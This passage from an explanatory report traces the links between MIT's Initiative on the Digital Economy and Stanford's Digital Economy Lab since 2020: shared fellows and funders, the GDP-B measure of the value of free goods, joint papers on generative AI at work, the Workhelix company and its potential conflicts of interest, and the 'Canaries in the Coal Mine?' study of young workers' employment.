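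McAfee's two uses of the comparison are also in tension. At the conference he cited it as evidence for a style of management, and in the earlier post as evidence for lighter regulation and more venture capital. All of these may matter, but a count of companies cannot show how much each contributes.

McAfee has also worked outside MIT, as a visiting fellow at Google and a co-founder of Workhelix, which advises businesses on AI. In November 2026, the World Economic Forum's *Andrew McAfee* listed Workhelix and the IDE among his current positions, but not Google, so the fellowship has probably ended.

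### A new executive director

David Verrill retired as executive director in 2026, after nearly 40 years at MIT. The annual conference in April was his last in the post. His successor, Colleen Berger, had spent almost two decades at IBM and later directed executive education at MIT Sloan. She was running a consulting firm before she joined the IDE, according to the initiative's *Colleen Berger*.

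Berger is responsible for strategy, operations and relations with companies and donors. Corporate membership cost $50,000 a year in 2025, with a commitment of three or five years. Members get early access to research, places at events and the chance to have a student team work on one of their problems. Albert Scerbo, the associate director, handles membership enquiries and wrote the introduction to the 2026 conference report.

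As of December 2026, Aral is director of the IDE, McAfee is co-director and Berger is executive director. The IDE calls Aral "Co-Director" on its partnerships page but director in its conference report from a few months earlier, and it was already using the two titles loosely in Brynjolfsson's time.

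## What has connected the MIT and Stanford centres since 2020

In July 2020 Christie Ko, who had just left the IDE to become executive director of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, told The Stanford Daily about plans for possible joint work with MIT. Little institutional collaboration seems to have followed. There is no public record of the centres making a formal agreement, sharing a fund or running an event together. The connections since then have been personal, through people with posts at both places, papers with authors at both, and a company.

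The centres share some backers, though the Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists no MIT body among its funders. Its listed funders include Capgemini, which sponsored IDE research in 2019, and Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, which supported Neil Thompson's work at MIT. Eric Schmidt sits on the IDE's advisory board, and two of his philanthropic organisations fund the Stanford lab. In a field this small, the same companies and foundations fund much of the research, so shared backers are weak evidence of coordination.

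The Stanford lab also held its own events. Its annual workshop in November 2021 was about measuring productivity and the effects of automation and AI. This was Brynjolfsson's old subject, and the IDE had no group for it at the time. SIEPR's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Annual Workshop* (2021) names the lab as sponsor and mentions no partner at MIT.

### People with posts at both centres

Alex "Sandy" Pentland is the most senior person connecting the two centres. He joined the Stanford lab in spring 2024 as a centre fellow and faculty lead for research on digital platforms and society, according to Stanford HAI's *Digital Economy Lab Fellow Alex “Sandy” Pentland*. He still headed an IDE group that November, so he had a leading role at both centres for at least several months. He also remains Toshiba Professor at MIT, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

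Pentland planned to continue his work on data and society at Stanford. He wanted to test changes to social media, such as a pause before people reply to or forward a post, and he argued that anyone who wants to control AI has to control the data it uses. The pause resembles the accuracy prompts that David Rand was studying at MIT. Pentland also joined Brynjolfsson, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the law professor Nate Persily on *The Digitalist Papers*, a series of essays about how technology might improve government.

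Further down, the overlap is mostly among digital fellows, whom both centres appoint. At least six people have held the title at both:

| Fellow | University | Doctoral study at MIT |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Beane | California, Santa Barbara | Yes |
| Seth Benzell | Chapman | No |
| Avinash Collis | Carnegie Mellon | Yes |
| Daniel Rock | Pennsylvania (Wharton School) | Yes |
| Sebastian Steffen | Boston College | Yes |
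| Marshall Van Alstyne | Boston University | Yes |

The evidence is strongest for Beane, Collis and Steffen, who are listed in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Directory* and have fellows' pages at Stanford. Rock also has a Stanford page, but his IDE title comes from an older edition of the directory. Benzell and Van Alstyne are in the newer edition, but their Stanford titles come from *Seth Benzell* (MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future) and *Marshall Van Alstyne* (Luohan Academy), so one or both Stanford appointments may have lapsed. Kristina McElheran of the University of Toronto could be a seventh. Stanford HAI's *Kristina McElheran* mentions a Stanford fellowship and a continuing IDE appointment, which may not be a fellowship.

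Five of the six studied for their doctorates at MIT, and several have written papers with Brynjolfsson. The overlap therefore looks like a network of his former students and co-authors, most of whom had ties to the IDE before the Stanford lab existed. A fellowship is also a loose affiliation, since the IDE asks its fellows for advice and feedback while their own universities pay their salaries.

### GDP-B, a project that moved with its author

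GDP-B (B for benefits) is meant to capture the value of free services, which add little to GDP because GDP is based on what people pay. Brynjolfsson began the work at MIT with Collis, then a doctoral student there, and Felix Eggers, a marketing researcher at the University of Groningen.

They asked people how much money they would accept to give something up. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, which they published in 2019, each participant chose between keeping Facebook and going without it for a month in return for a sum that varied at random from person to person. The share of people who accepted each sum gives a demand curve, and the sum that half of them would accept is the median value. To encourage honest answers, the researchers picked about one participant in 200 and carried out that person's choice, paying only those who stayed off Facebook.

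The median was about $48 a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017, and summaries of the research usually give it as $40 to $50. With the economists Erwin Diewert and Kevin Fox, the three then worked out how to add such values to national accounts. In simplified form,

growth in GDP-B ≈ growth in GDP + (yearly increase in the benefit from free goods ÷ GDP)

They estimated that Facebook alone would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth since its launch in 2004. As a rough check, if 200 million American users each valued Facebook at $45 a month, it would be worth $108 billion a year to them, or about 0.55% of GDP in 2017. Spread over 13 years, that is 0.04 points a year, just below the low end of the estimate. The correction is small compared with official growth, which averaged a little under 2% a year over the same period, but it covers only one website.

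A well-known weakness of the method is that people usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Social media poses a harder problem, since people may use a service mainly because everyone else does. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a 2023 working paper. The students wanted money to leave TikTok on their own, but on average would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave it together. GDP-B would count TikTok as a benefit to those students, though it is not obvious that it should.

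At Stanford, Brynjolfsson extended the method to more countries. *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, a 2023 working paper he wrote with Collis and others, including Meta employees, covered ten digital goods and nearly 40,000 people in 13 countries. He and his co-authors estimated the total benefit at more than $2.5 trillion a year, about 6% of the countries' combined GDP, and found that poorer people and countries gained more relative to their incomes. In the Wall Street Journal in August 2025, Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the method to generative AI. American users wanted $98 on average to give it up for a month, or about $97 billion a year across 82 million users.

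These are all one-off estimates. The regular index that the IDE had promised for 2020 does not seem to have appeared. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Avinash Collis*, Collis asks for a "dashboard" that would put GDP and productivity beside measures of happiness. He does not want GDP-B to replace the official figure. A dashboard is probably more realistic than a replacement, since statistical offices would be reluctant to base an official number on what people say they would accept in an experiment.

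### Papers with authors at both universities

The best-known paper by researchers from both universities is *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, which the Quarterly Journal of Economics published in 2025. Li is a professor at MIT Sloan, and Raymond was a doctoral student there when the first version came out in 2023. Li does not head an IDE research group, so the paper is more a collaboration between Stanford and MIT than between the two centres.

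They studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. In 2020 and 2021 the company gave its agents a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3. The tool followed their chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. Because the company introduced the tool in stages, the researchers could compare agents who had just received it with agents still waiting for it.

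Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gains went mainly to newer and less skilled agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors think the tool spread the habits of the best agents to everyone else.

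This was some of the first good evidence from a real workplace, and it is still sound as a study of that workplace. But it covers one company and one kind of job, with a language model that is now several generations old. It also measured the work of people who had jobs, so it doesn't show how many agents the company would need once each could do more.

John Horton heads one of the IDE's groups. He and Brynjolfsson began surveying Americans about remote work in April 2020, when both were at MIT, and continued after Brynjolfsson moved to Stanford. *How Many Americans Work Remotely?*, a 2023 working paper they wrote with Rock and four others, reports the results of a nationally representative survey from October 2020. Among people who had been employed throughout the pandemic, 31.6% always worked from home and 21.9% did so sometimes or rarely, for a total of 53.5%.

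The government's main household survey had put the figure for that month at about 21%, less than half the other survey's estimate. Much of the gap comes from the wording. The official question was whether people had worked from home "because of the coronavirus pandemic", so it left out anyone who already worked from home before the pandemic. The two surveys also covered somewhat different groups of workers.

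The IDE has also continued to list some of Brynjolfsson's work. Its page for Steffen includes an item by Steffen, Brynjolfsson, John Bai and Chi Wan from May 2021, ten months after Brynjolfsson left.

### Workhelix

Brynjolfsson and McAfee stopped running a research centre together in 2020, but in 2022 they founded the company Workhelix with Rock and James Milin, who became chief executive. AI Fund's *Workhelix* lists Brynjolfsson and McAfee as co-chairmen and Rock as director of research. The company therefore connects the director of the Stanford lab with the co-director of the IDE more directly than anything the centres have set up.

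Workhelix breaks each job at a client company into tasks and scores every task for how much generative AI could speed it up. It uses the scores to draw up a plan for adopting AI, and later checks whether the AI is helping. Milin said in TechCrunch's *Workhelix taps years of research* that companies are often disappointed because they try to apply AI to whole divisions at once. The company says the scores draw on more than 450 million publicly available data points about 20,000 jobs and 300,000 activities.

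The idea goes back to Brynjolfsson's time at the IDE. In 2018 he, Rock and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?* They had people rate 2,069 work activities on 23 questions, such as whether the task has clear inputs and outputs, and combined the ratings into a score for each occupation. Most occupations had some tasks that suited machine learning, but almost none consisted entirely of them. Brynjolfsson told TechCrunch much the same about Workhelix's customers.

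A score of this kind is a prediction, and it can be wrong about what a model does when given the task, which Thompson's team at MIT later tested. A company can also fail to turn a faster task into a saving. Workhelix says it also measures results, but its customers' results are private, so outsiders cannot check how well the scores work.

The product came out in April 2024. Early in 2025 the company raised $15 million in a round led by AIX Ventures. Other investors included Reid Hoffman, who had taken part in the Stanford lab's launch; Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer; and Jeff Dean, the chief scientist at Google DeepMind. Shaun Johnson of AIX Ventures said part of the appeal was that the three academics had "amazing access to the Fortune 500 C-suite". Some of that access comes from their years of running centres that large companies pay to join.

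Accenture, a consulting firm, is both a customer of Workhelix and an investor in it. Accenture said it would build Workhelix's tools into the training service it sells to other companies. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, its November 2024 conference on generative AI featured Accenture's chief AI officer, Lan Guan, as a speaker, a few months before TechCrunch reported the investment.

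All this creates a potential conflict of interest. Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Rock study whether AI makes companies more productive, and their own company, Workhelix, does better if executives believe it will. Workhelix and the Stanford lab also share some sources of money. Nasdaq and Autodesk both fund the lab and are listed as Workhelix customers by Simplify, a job-listings site and not a strong source. Jeff Wilke, a former Amazon executive, has backed Workhelix and, with his wife Liesl, given money to the lab.

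The founders have been open about Workhelix. Brynjolfsson names it in his World Economic Forum biography, Rock names it in his Stanford Digital Economy Lab biography, and MIT News has publicised McAfee's part in it. No one appears to have publicly accused any of them of slanting their research to suit the company, and business-school professors often start companies. But a line in a biography is a fairly weak safeguard. A list of companies that are both Workhelix customers and sponsors of either centre would be more useful, though neither centre publishes one.

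### "Canaries in the Coal Mine?"

The Stanford lab's most widely discussed paper has no MIT author. Brynjolfsson wrote *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025) with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, both at Stanford. They studied whether people were already losing jobs to generative AI, using monthly records on several million workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States and a funder of the lab.

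They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, mainly using scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Rock, Pamela Mishkin and two other researchers. They then divided the occupations into five groups and followed employment in each group by age. Between late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service. Employment kept growing for older workers in the same occupations, and for young workers in less exposed ones such as nursing aides.

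Their main estimate compares occupations within the same company and month, so that a bad year for the company does not count as an effect of AI. On that basis, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to the least exposed. A revised version that November raised the estimate to 16%. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, rather than for help or to learn. Pay hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that employment fell because AI can replace book learning more easily than what people learn on the job, and new graduates have mostly book learning.

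The leading objection, made by the Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), is that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall months before ChatGPT was released. The decline began in the spring of 2022, just as the Federal Reserve started to raise interest rates. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and may simply have been cutting back.

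Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the occupations most exposed to AI are not especially sensitive to interest rates, and that within companies the clear decline dates only from 2024. They had already shown that the result holds when they exclude technology companies or computer occupations. These findings answer the simplest version of the objection, but they don't entirely rule out that companies short of money stop hiring juniors first, especially in the office jobs that also happen to be exposed to AI.

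Evidence from outside ADP's records is thinner. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, looked at a government household survey and found no general rise in unemployment among workers in exposed occupations. But people aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in those occupations, a result that was only just statistically significant. That fits the Stanford finding and suggests that companies are hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing the ones they have.
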